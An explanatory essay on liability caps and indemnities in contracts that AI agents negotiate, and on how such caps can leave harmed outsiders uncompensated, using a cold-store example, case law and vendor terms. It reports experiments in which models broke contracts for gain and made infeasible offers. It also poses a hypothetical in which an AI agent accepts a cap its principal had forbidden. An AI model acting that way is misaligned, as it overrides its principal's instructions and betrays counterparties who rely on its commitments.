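# Contractual liability caps between AI agents and the risk they shift onto third parties

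## Liability caps and the people they do not bind

A liability cap is a contract term that sets the most one party can owe the other. A firm that sells a service for 10,000 a year might limit its liability for mistakes to 10,000. Such caps are common in business contracts, including those that AI agents now negotiate for firms and individuals. If a mistake injures someone who never signed the contract, such as a passer-by or a customer's customer, the cap does not bind that person, but it can still affect how much money they receive.

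*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an AI agent as software that perceives the world, reasons, and acts on its own to carry out a user's instructions, for instance by both planning and booking a holiday. The person or firm the AI agent acts for is its principal, and the principal owes whatever the AI agent agrees to. In a dispute over a liability cap, a third party is someone who never agreed to the contract but is harmed by its performance. Lawyers who write about agency use "third party" for the outsider with whom an agent does business, but in such a dispute that outsider is one of the two contracting parties.

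### The terms that divide a loss

Commercial contracts typically limit both the amount and the kind of damages an injured party can claim (Stanton, 2025, *Risk, Reimagined*). A cap limits the amount, and an exclusion removes a kind of loss. Two other terms, the indemnity and the right of recourse, determine who ultimately pays when someone outside the contract brings a claim.

| Term | What it does | Sample clause |
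|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Sets the most one party can owe the other | "The supplier's total liability will not exceed the fees paid in the last twelve months." |
| Exclusion | Removes a kind of loss from what a party can claim at all | "Neither party is liable for the other's lost profits." |
| Indemnity | Commits one party to cover claims that others bring against the other party | "The supplier will pay any claim that an outsider brings against the customer over the supplier's work." |
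| Recourse | Lets a party who has to pay a victim recover the money from another party who was at fault | "If the customer compensates someone for harm that the supplier's fault caused, the supplier will repay the customer." |

The parties can set a cap as a fixed sum, a multiple of the contract price, or the greater or lesser of the two. Stanton, who interviewed a dozen commercial dealmakers, gives the example of a services contract with a general cap of one year's fees and a cap of four times the fees for data security failures. The same contract does not cap some liabilities, including those for personal injury and property damage caused by a party's negligence. These exceptions vary considerably between contracts. The law firm Clifford Chance reports in *Agentic AI* (2026) that suppliers of AI agents commonly cap their liability at the fees paid. An exclusion applies regardless of the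 cap. If a contract excludes lost profits, a customer who loses 5,000 in profits recovers none of it, even if the cap is 10,000.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the claims it describes. Common Paper, which publishes free standard contracts for software sales, gives a typical case in which the seller has agreed to cover the customer if an outsider alleges that the product infringes the outsider's intellectual property. Recourse overlaps with indemnity but depends on fault, and the law sometimes grants it without any clause, as when one of several wrongdoers pays the victim and asks the others to contribute. A cap can limit either. Stanton notes that many contracts exclude indemnities for outsiders' claims from the standard cap, and that some lawyers doubt whether a cap should apply to them at all. If an indemnity is subject to a cap of 10,000, it provides at most 10,000 towards a victim's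 claim, however large the claim is.

### Promises to one party, duties to everyone

Contract law makes a party liable to the other party for breaking a promise, while tort law makes people liable to anyone they wrongfully harm, even without a contract. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, built its July 2026 statement on AI harms around this distinction. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a summary by Whittaker, a lawyer from the statement's expert group, reports the Taskforce's view that firms in an AI supply chain will mostly allocate losses among themselves by contract. For people with no contract to rely on, the main route to compensation is a negligence claim.

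To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the injurer owed a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. Economists use "care" for any effort or money spent to make an accident less likely. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) uses this sense of the word to describe negligence as a rule under which the injurer pays only if their care fell below a level the courts choose, called due care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Shavell describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

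English law also applies strict liability to defective products, but this covers AI only when a maker has built it into something physical, such as a robot. When nobody was at fault and no strict rule or warranty applies, the victim generally bears the loss (Enyo Law, *Liability in the Age of AI*, 2026). Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only the harm and its cause. A negligence claim also requires proof of how careful the injurer was and should have been, and the injurer tends to hold much of that evidence.

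A cap normally binds only the people who agreed to it, because contract liability rests on agreement. In *Kitz Corp. v. Transcon Shipping Specialists, Inc.* (1996), the New York Court of Appeals had to decide whom a $50 cap bound after a lamp worth $886,000 was damaged. A collector in Japan had bought the lamp through the auction house Christie's, which hired Transcon to crate it and another firm, Radix, to arrange delivery. Radix hired a trucking company, J & J, to drive it across New York to the airport. The lamp reached Japan damaged. The collector sued Transcon, and Transcon sought contribution from J & J and others. J & J replied that its contract with Radix capped its liability at $50.

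The court refused to enforce the cap against Transcon because Transcon had no contract or continuing relationship with J & J and had not helped choose it, and nobody had proved that Transcon knew of the limit. A firm that had chosen the trucker itself, or had known its terms, might therefore have had a weaker case.

The trade magazine SDM describes a similar American appeal, in which the court held that limits on lawsuits agreed between a security company and its client did not bind people outside the contract. SDM adds that an indemnity in the contract would have shifted the liability to the building's owners or their insurer. That would not have changed the victims' right to sue.

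A contract binds only its parties, so a liability cap does not by itself reduce what a victim may claim. It may still reduce what the victim can collect, because the defendant may have been relying on money from the other party to the contract that the cap prevents it from recovering. Courts have not settled how this works among several AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal infrastructure for autonomous systems, notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left open how a division of risk agreed in advance interacts with negligence, agency and vicarious liability (responsibility for someone else's wrong). The paper ranks this as the most significant legal question that its scheme leaves for later work.

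### Why firms agree to caps

A liability cap is, in itself, an ordinary contract term. Limitation of liability, price and indemnification are still the terms that companies negotiate most, according to World Commerce & Contracting's *Most Negotiated Terms 2024*. American sales law expressly lets buyers and sellers limit damages by agreement, as ACC Docket's *Limitation-of-Liability Clauses in Commercial Contracting* explains.

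One reason sellers want caps is that a service can cause a loss much larger than its price. Suppose a supplier charges $10,000 for a program, and one sale in ten thousand ends in a loss of $1 billion. The average loss per sale is then $100,000, and a supplier with unlimited liability would have to charge more than $100,000 to stay in business. One lawyer told Stanton that the deal would be unlikely to get done at such prices. With a cap of one year's fees, the supplier knows the most it could owe under each contract and can quote a price. The cap also makes the supplier easier to insure, because an insurer can work out the most the supplier might owe its customers. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) notes that insurers often watch these terms closely.

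On July 19, 2024, a defective update from the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and, by early estimates, caused more than $5 billion in damage. Stanton reports that Delta Air Lines alone claims to have lost more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike maintains that its contract caps what it owes Delta "in the single millions".

Buyers object that the supplier controls the product and ought to stand behind it. Price is part of the answer, since a buyer who accepts a cap can ask to pay less and can insure against losses above it. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law*, counts risk sharing among the main reasons people make contracts. A seller who dislikes risk will charge for bearing it, so both sides may prefer lower damages. If the buyer can insure its own loss, damages matter mainly as an incentive for the seller to perform. Shavell calls a contract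 mutually beneficial when no change to it could make both parties better off, and a contract with a cap can meet that definition.

The case for caps is weaker when one side has all the bargaining power. Lawyers told Stanton that the weaker party then often accepts a low cap on the stronger party's liability and unlimited liability for itself. The White House addressed the problem in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, because a software vendor that can avoid liability for data breaches has less reason to guard against them.

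### Costs that fall on outsiders

Even a fair contract between equals can harm people who are not party to it. Shavell assumes that courts will usually serve the public by serving the contracting parties, because a contract ordinarily affects nobody else. When it does affect others, he holds that their well-being counts too. In economics, an externality is a cost that an activity places on people who did not agree to it. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Economic Analysis of*, credit Ronald Coase's 1960 article with founding the modern analysis of externalities and liability. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes a way for AI agents to make commitments they cannot break, also concedes that an agreement may serve its parties while harming others.

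Customers who know a product's risks pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer even without the threat of a lawsuit. Neighbours can't put the same pressure on the seller because they aren't buying anything. Tort law protects them instead by making whoever caused the harm pay for it.

Shavell sets out the effect with a short formula. Let *x* be the amount an injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm that an accident does. The total cost that society can expect is

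*x* + *p(x)h*,

and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest. More care is worth buying as long as each extra unit of money saves more than one unit of expected harm. Under strict liability, an injurer who can pay in full bears both parts of the sum, so the cheapest choice for the injurer is also the cheapest for everyone together.

Negligence leads to the same care if the courts set due care at the best level. An injurer who spends less than that becomes liable for *h*, and one who spends more gains nothing by it. When accidents happen anyway, a strictly liable injurer pays for them, while under negligence the victims of a careful injurer bear the loss. Strict liability in particular depends on the injurer having enough money to pay *h*. Lawyers and economists call an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages it owes.

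### The cold-store example

In a hypothetical case, a firm with assets of 100,000 operates a cold store, a refrigerated warehouse, close to other people's property. It pays a wealthy contractor, whose AI agent runs the refrigeration, 40,000 a year.

If the refrigeration system leaks, the neighbours lose 1,000,000. The chance of a leak in a given year is 2%. The contractor can cut that to 1% for the year by spending 8,000 on a precaution.

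The operator is strictly liable to the neighbours, who need only prove that the leak came from its store and what it cost them. To sue the contractor, they would have to prove negligence, and they lack the evidence. This is plausible where an AI agent was in control, because the steps between an AI system's input and its output are often opaque, as Enyo Law notes in its account of the Taskforce's statement, and nobody may be able to reconstruct them afterwards. Under English law, the neighbours also could not treat the AI agent as the contractor's employee. Whittaker explains that AI is not a legal person, so no one can be vicariously liable for what it does.

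The operator buys the contractor's services through its own AI agent, and the two AI agents negotiate the contract without the neighbours' involvement. The agents may agree to cap the contractor's liability to the operator at one year's fees (40,000).

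## How AI agents come to agree liability terms

Two leading AI companies set a cap of one year's fees in their contracts with business customers, the same cap as in the cold-store example. A firm that builds an AI agent on one of their models has to accept those terms first, so one cap is already in force before the agent negotiates anything.

### The terms AI companies offer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. They also exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. Both limits extend to tort claims, so a customer cannot avoid them by suing for negligence instead of breach of contract. Neither limit applies to the indemnities each side gives the other.

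Anthropic's indemnity covers claims that the customer's paid use of the service, or the output it produces, infringes someone's intellectual property. It does not cover injuries, property damage or financial loss. The customer covers claims against Anthropic over data the customer supplied or uses that broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and leaves the customer to judge whether an output is fit to use and whether a person should check it first.

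The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses has the same twelve-month cap, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to the agreement, shows that the exclusion of indirect losses was still in place in August 2026.

In the May 2025 version, the customer's indemnity is much wider than OpenAI's. OpenAI covers intellectual property claims, while the customer covers any outsider's claim related to an application it has built on OpenAI's models, and no cap applies. Suppose the contractor in the cold-store example built its refrigeration system this way and pays OpenAI 3,000 a year. If the neighbours sued OpenAI for their 1,000,000, the contractor would have to cover the whole claim. If they sued the contractor and won, the contractor could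 normally recover at most 3,000 from OpenAI, and only if it had a valid claim against OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, set separate rules for its AI agents. Users are responsible for whatever the agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and must set suitable limits and review the agents' actions. OpenAI's promise to cover intellectual property claims over output lapses in several situations, such as when the customer has altered the output or combined it with another company's product. OpenAI offers no indemnity for features still in testing. Google Cloud makes a similar promise to its customers, covering intellectual property claims over both its models' output and the data Google used to train them.

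TermScout, a company that compares contracts, reported in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while 33% offered indemnities for intellectual property claims.

Most of the harm an AI agent can do to outsiders does not involve intellectual property. Clifford Chance lists incorrect orders to suppliers, biased rejections of job applicants and misleading information to customers. The firm that deployed the agent has to answer such claims, and the usual indemnities do not let it pass the cost to the agent's supplier. The firm often cannot recover its own losses either, because AI suppliers tend to exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, which are what a firm suffers when an agent misprices a product or deletes a database.

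Customers with large contracts can sometimes negotiate higher caps and wider indemnities, but Clifford Chance thinks this may not be possible for off-the-shelf products. An AI agent buying such a product would accept the cap along with the price, as a human buyer does by clicking "I agree". Many caps will probably arise this way, without bargaining.

### Whom the agreement binds

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Two electronic agents can form a contract for the people who use them, even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. Someone whose agent agreed to a liability cap therefore cannot escape it merely by showing that nobody had read it.

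The Act applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct. It leaves the rest of contract law in place, so a principal can still argue that a term is grossly unfair or that the other side knew of a mistake. The Act also protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's program, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10, and has no chance to correct it. This protection covers only the individual's own errors, so it does not help a principal whose AI agent has accepted a bad term.

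In their official commentary, the drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool and hold whoever uses it responsible for the result. They had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions, but they also foresaw software that could learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to adapt the definition to it.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has no force until a national legislature enacts it. It lets the parties agree in advance on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed on one, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to perform them. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect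 it.

These rules matter most when an AI agent exceeds its authority. Suppose the cold-store operator had told its AI agent to reject any cap below 500,000, and the AI agent accepted 40,000 anyway. If a human representative had done this, a court would ask whether the operator's conduct had led the contractor to believe the representative could agree to such a term. Lawyers call authority created in this way apparent authority. It would bind the operator even if the representative had disobeyed instructions the contractor could not see.

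If the law treats the AI agent as a tool, the agent's acts count as the operator's own and the private instruction makes no difference. Under the Model Law, the operator would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the cap and that the contractor knew or should have known this. That would be difficult because a cap of one year's fees is so common. A cap of 40 would be easier to challenge.

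A human who claims authority they do not have may personally owe the other party damages. An AI agent has no money and is not a legal person, so a contractor who relied on an agent's false claim of authority could pursue only the operator. The operator could not easily pass its loss to the AI company, because terms like OpenAI's make users responsible for their AI agents' transactions.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on Quoine's trading platform. Quoine had cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake, but the majority ruled against it. Because the programs always gave the same output for the same input, the judges considered what the programmer of B2C2's program had known when he wrote it. They found that he had not known anyone would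 trade with it by mistake.

An AI agent built on a language model writes its replies as it goes, and its principal may have given it only a few lines of instructions. The Singapore judges did not have to decide whose knowledge should count in that situation.

### How AI agents bargain

Several experiments published in 2026 tested what AI agents agree to when they can choose their own terms. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had pairs of models negotiate a supply contract and, in a separate test, had models carry out contracts the researchers wrote. In the main setting, one AI agent bought regular deliveries of cooked dishes and the other represented the caterer. They could exchange up to 50 rounds of messages and add any terms they liked, but had to state core terms such as prices and quantities explicitly. The contract would then run for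 eleven weeks, during which ingredient prices could change, food could spoil and deliveries could go missing.

Three models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) played both roles in every combination, in six versions of the game. Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement. In about 24 of those agreements (15.1%), a party could expect to end up worse off than with no deal.

High uncertainty made it harder for the models to reach deals that benefited both sides. In the four versions without it, all nine pairings of models reached deals that did so on average. In the two versions with high uncertainty, seven pairings did so in one and only three in the other. A simple program that opened with high demands and lowered them as the deadline approached could still find deals that suited both sides. When the models played the caterer, they also made infeasible proposals in 11% to 31%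 of cases, depending on the model. An AI agent that promises more than its principal can deliver exposes the principal to the kind of claim that a liability cap limits.

None of the agreements contained a contingency clause, which sets out what happens if events do not go to plan. The caterer could have offered, for example, to make up a missed delivery the following week or to accept a lower payment. The models added such clauses when the prompt encouraged them to, but the clauses barely raised the chance that both sides could keep the contract.

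AI agents that draft a contract from scratch may leave out a liability cap, because it deals with what happens when things go wrong. Without a cap, contract law normally requires a party that breaks the contract to pay for the full foreseeable loss. An operator whose AI agent did not discuss liability could therefore be better off than one whose AI agent accepted the contractor's standard form. Unless the principal's instructions mention liability, a cap is more likely to come from that form than from the agents' own drafting.

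#### Keeping the contract

Sajja and Zimmermann then tested whether the models would keep their side of a contract. The opponent was a program that honoured the contract as long as the model did. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. As the supplier, Claude Opus 5 broke it first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. The rate was no lower when contracts were easier to keep.

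In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered food until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of the ingredients. It then stopped, reasoning that losing the payments was cheaper than cooking. A liability cap would affect this calculation because it limits what a breach can cost. However, the game had no courts or damages, and the researchers told the models only to maximize their gains. When the researchers prohibited breaches, or told the models that they would deal with the same party again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models also earned less. A principal can therefore influence how reliable its AI agent is, but may have to give up some profit.

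#### Weak models and bad deals

Liang and Xu (2026) ran a much larger test in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, with 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The AI agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. With the weakest group of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

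The strongest models' clean record is hard to reconcile with the catering experiment, which also used advanced models but where 15.1% of deals were bad. The results probably differ because Liang and Xu gave the AI agents formulas for their profits, so a model could check an offer by arithmetic, while the AI agents in the catering experiment had to work out how a contract would turn out over eleven uncertain weeks. Judging a liability cap is closer to the catering task, because the operator's AI agent would have to estimate the chance of a leak, the harm to people it has never dealt with, and how likely they are to sue.

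Liang and Xu also measured how the two sides divided the gains. When two OpenAI models bargained with each other, the buyer got 40% of the gain on average, compared with 50% for Google's models and 70% for Alibaba's. The prompts also told each side how patient to be, and this had a larger effect, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain. If bargaining over liability works the same way, the size of a cap could depend on which models the two sides use and how patient their instructions tell them to be, as well as on the risk.

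#### Contracts that enforce themselves

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let models negotiate contracts that were enforced in a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a small board of coloured squares, and each step requires them to give up a chip of the matching colour. Each player holds red or blue chips but not both, so on many boards a player needs the other's help to finish. Without a contract, players can promise to give up chips for each other's steps and then refuse, and they failed to keep 32% of these promises on average.

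One kind of contract turned the agreed payments into code that transferred the chips automatically. If a player did not have enough of the chips it had promised, its score dropped to zero. The researchers set this penalty, and the players could not bargain over it. This is nearly the opposite of a liability cap, because a player who fell one chip short lost its whole score.

Six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. They accepted contracts 86% of the time. Coded contracts raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language, which a separate model interpreted at every turn, did worse. On boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 46% of games with an ordinary-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a coded one.

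The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many steps as the coded ones, but usually not quite enough to finish, so the players still had to trade. Models with an ordinary-language contract traded less, and when they turned down a trade, they usually said their contract made it unnecessary. The operator's AI agent could make the same mistake with an indemnity, treating the contractor's promise to cover outsiders' claims as full protection and overlooking the clause that caps it at 40,000.

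CT-Bench also provides evidence on unequal bargaining power. Stanton's interviewees described weaker parties accepting one-sided caps. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other could not, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68%, and the stronger player gained nothing significant from its position. But when the players bargained over points instead of steps, only one player received any points from the other in 39% of cases. Current models are well ahead of those tested and may be better at exploiting a strong position.

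#### Terms that work on people but not on AI agents

*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with people in a problem economists call hold-up. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the adapted product. After the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer $1,000, and the seller does better to accept and lose $7,000 than to refuse and lose $8,000. A seller who expects this will not adapt the product, even though adapting it would create more value than it costs.

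A contract can solve the problem by giving the buyer an option to buy at $15,000 and ruling out any other sale. The buyer will use the option only if the seller has adapted the product, and the seller then makes $7,000. If the buyer is allowed to let the option lapse and offer a different price, the seller in theory loses this protection, because the buyer can go back to offering $1,000.

People do not behave quite as the theory predicts. Yao and colleagues took their human figures from a laboratory experiment that Hoppe and Schmitz published in 2011, then had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play 1,440 rounds of the same game.

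| Contract | People: seller adapted | AI agents: seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None; the buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| None, but the rules mention $15,000 as a usual price | No human figure | 0% |
| Automatic sale at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% (no buyer signed) |
| Option to buy at $15,000, with no other sale possible | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option to buy at $15,000, or offer another price | 67.2% | 0% |

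The renegotiable option made people much more willing to invest, although the buyer could ignore it. Hoppe and Schmitz attribute this to the contract's effect on what each party feels entitled to, even where it does not force anyone to pay. The AI agents acted only on what the contract could enforce. One Claude seller reasoned that the buyer would do better by declining the option and offering about zero, so it did not adapt the product. The human results come from a separate experiment with different instructions and incentives, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the difference between 67.2% and 0% is large.

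Some human contractors may take more care than a low cap makes profitable, out of professional pride or a feeling that the customer deserves it. The hold-up results suggest that principals should not count on AI agents to do the same. Those results barely changed when the researchers removed the instruction to maximize profit, but in the catering experiment, an explicit ban on breaking contracts changed the models' behavior. A principal that wants its AI agent to take care probably has to tell it to, or agree to terms that make care profitable.

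#### The missing outsider

The AI agents in these four experiments were not asked to bargain over a liability limit, and none of the experiments included an outsider whom a deal could harm. Their measures of success therefore leave out harm to outsiders. Sajja and Zimmermann, for example, count a contract as mutually beneficial if both parties gain from it, so a contract that benefited the operator and the contractor but cost the neighbours 1,000,000 would still qualify.

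Because the AI agents pay attention to enforceable payoffs, they would plausibly respond to a cap as economic theory predicts. It would take a separate test, with a third player, to find out whether two AI agents would seek a low cap because someone else bears part of the loss. The researchers could make the third player bear a loss whenever an accident happens, let the other two choose the cap and how much care to take, and compare the results with a game in which the third player has a say.

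Models can propose terms that go beyond price. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), people negotiated the sale of a web address. GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side separately and in confidence, and suggested a revised deal, which both sides accepted 87% of the time. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that the people's own agreements almost never contained. So the lack of contingency clauses in the catering contracts probably reflects what the prompts asked for more than what models can draft. The revised deals still needed only the buyer's and seller's consent.

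### Commercial use and the cost of bargaining

Companies already use AI agents to negotiate, mostly on one side of the deal. Liang and Xu report that Walmart has deployed AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. Boeing, BP and other large buyers use similar services. In consumer markets, a tool called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. Yao and colleagues write that Meta's Muse, released in 2026, can negotiate on behalf of its user.

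Examples with AI agents on both sides are closer to trials. In Anthropic's Project Deal, employees' AI agents traded real personal belongings with each other, and no human approved the individual steps. An international research competition produced more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. The technical groundwork for more is in place, since over 150 organizations support Agent2Agent, a common protocol that lets different firms' AI agents find and contact each other. Yao and colleagues still describe firms handing both buying and selling to profit-maximizing AI agents as a possible next step.

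Much of the interest in such contracts rests on the claim that AI agents could dramatically lower the cost of making deals and allow agreements tailored to each pair of parties. Wyse and colleagues cite *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 paper by the economist Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, for this idea. A company with thousands of small suppliers cannot afford to have lawyers negotiate a separate cap with each of them, but an AI agent could set a higher cap for a supplier that handles dangerous equipment than for one that prints brochures.

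The experiments do not yet show that the savings are large, because they measured how good the deals were for the parties, not what it would have cost people to reach the same deals. Liang and Xu's AI agents also took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Their stronger models took longer than the weaker ones but reached better outcomes. Even if each negotiation costs almost nothing, a firm that lets a weak model conclude thousands of contracts will repeat the model's errors thousands of times.

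Cheaper bargaining could in principle help outsiders too. The title of Shahidi's paper refers to Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were free, those who cause an externality and those it affects could settle it between themselves. In the cold-store example, the precaution costs 8,000 and cuts the chance of a 1,000,000 loss by one percentage point, which lowers the neighbours' expected loss by 10,000. If the neighbours had no right to compensation, they could offer the contractor 9,000 to take the precaution, and both sides would gain.

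To make that offer, the neighbours would need to know that the cold store posed a risk and how much reducing that risk would cost. They would also have to agree on how to share the payment, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. AI agents could take over some of this work. But the operator and the contractor can make their own contract without waiting for the neighbours, and AI agents make that contract easier to negotiate too.

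## How a cap between two parties can leave a third party unpaid

The neighbours' chance of compensation depends partly on a contract they have never seen. A liability cap can reduce what they collect by limiting the money that reaches the firm they sue. An indemnity, a fixed fund or a chain of subcontracts can have a similar effect. Sometimes the law also gives a victim no claim against the firm that has the money.

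### A poor operator with a capped claim

Suppose a mistake by the contractor's AI agent causes a leak. The neighbours sue the operator and win 1,000,000. The operator has 100,000 of its own, plus a claim against the contractor for the loss the mistake caused.

Without a cap, the operator recovers 1,000,000 from the contractor and pays the neighbours in full. With a cap of 40,000, the operator can pay them only 140,000, leaving 860,000 of their loss unpaid.

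The cap saves the contractor 960,000. The operator, which agreed to the cap, bears 100,000 of that amount, and the neighbours, who did not agree to it, bear the other 860,000.

In general, if the harm is *H*, the operator's assets are *A* and the cap is *C*, the victims collect *H* or *A* + *C*, whichever is smaller.

| Cap on the contractor's liability | Neighbours collect | Neighbours lose | Operator has left |
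|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 140,000 | 860,000 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1,000,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

Up to 900,000, any increase in the cap goes to the neighbours. Above that, only the operator benefits.

The arithmetic depends on the operator being able to claim from the contractor as soon as it becomes liable to the neighbours. Under some contracts, a party can recover only what it has already paid. An operator with 100,000 cannot pay out 1,000,000 first, so even an uncapped promise of this kind might do little for its neighbours. The House of Lords enforced such a term in *The Fanti* (1990), where the insurers of insolvent shipowners owed nothing because the shipowners had not paid the cargo owners' claims.

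The figures also hold only if the contractor's money goes to the neighbours ahead of the operator's other creditors. In an insolvency, it would usually go to the creditors as a group. Suppose the operator also owes 250,000 to suppliers who rank equally with the neighbours. The neighbours then hold 80% of the claims, so they collect 880,000 without the cap and 112,000 with it. If the operator instead owes the 250,000 to a bank with security over all its assets, including the claim against the contractor, the bank is paid first, and the neighbours collect 850,000 without the cap and nothing with it.

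Finally, the operator has to prove that the contractor broke the contract or was at fault. This may be easier for the operator than for the neighbours, because a contract can give a customer access to the supplier's records. However, Clifford Chance warns that older technology contracts often give customers no right to see an AI agent's logs or to get the supplier's help with an investigation. An operator with such a contract might recover nothing, even if the contract has no cap.

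The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms contains a similar case, in which a public hospital trust buys a diagnostic tool from an AI developer and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust owes its patients a "non-delegable" duty, so it stays liable even if it hands the work to someone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that this applies even if the trust was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that the trust can then ask the developer to contribute, unless their contract prevents or limits this.

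A hospital trust is backed by public money, so the patient will be compensated whatever the terms of the contract. If a small, uninsured clinic owed the same duty and had accepted a low cap, its patient might not be compensated.

### When the cap makes no difference

If the neighbours could prove that the contractor was negligent, they could sue it directly for 1,000,000. The cap would not normally bind them, and the operator's inability to pay would not matter.

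In the United States, a victim who sues directly may not have to prove negligence. If a court treats an AI agent as a product, the victim can sue any company in the agent's supply chain, usually under strict liability (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). If the court treats it as a service, the victim usually has to prove that the provider was negligent. Whether software counts as a product or a service depends on the facts of the case.

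The cap also makes no difference to the neighbours if the operator can pay. An operator with 2,000,000 would pay them in full, recover 40,000 from the contractor and bear the remaining 960,000. Nor does the cap affect the neighbours in small accidents, since the operator can cover any loss up to 140,000 even with the cap. And if the contractor had only 40,000, removing the cap would not get the neighbours any more money.

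### Indemnities from a party that cannot pay

An indemnity can leave the neighbours worse off than a cap. Suppose the operator's AI agent agrees that the operator will cover all liability for harm to outsiders, even when the contractor is at fault. If the operator tried to recover the neighbours' 1,000,000 loss from the contractor, the contractor could claim the same amount back under the indemnity. The neighbours would collect the operator's 100,000 and bear the remaining 900,000 themselves.

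The indemnity does not release the contractor from its own liability. A neighbour who can prove negligence can still collect from the contractor, which then bears the risk that the operator cannot reimburse it. But the contractor's claim for reimbursement may compete with the claims of other victims. Suppose one neighbour, a farmer, has the evidence to win 400,000 from the contractor, while the others are together owed 600,000 and can sue only the operator. The contractor pays the farmer and claims 400,000 from the operator under the indemnity. If the claims rank equally, the contractor takes 40,000 of the operator's 100,000 and the other neighbours share 60,000.

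English courts have enforced an indemnity of this kind even after a death. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. The man's widow won damages from the company, which relied on a contract term that required its customer to cover the claim. A statute prevents businesses from excluding liability for deaths caused by negligence, but the Court of Appeal held that it protects victims and does not control how firms share the cost. The widow already had a judgment against the company, so the indemnity did not reduce her damages. The neighbours are in a weaker position because they can sue only the firm that gave the indemnity.

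Indemnities often run from smaller firms to larger ones. OpenAI's business terms, for example, have required customers to cover outsiders' claims over the applications they build. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organizations that use their systems. Those organizations often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm.

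### Deepwater Horizon

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, led to a well-documented test of such indemnities. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

BP's contract with Transocean divided responsibility for pollution by where it started. Transocean covered pollution from the rig above the water's surface, and BP covered pollution from the well, even if Transocean was negligent. BP had given Halliburton similar protection.

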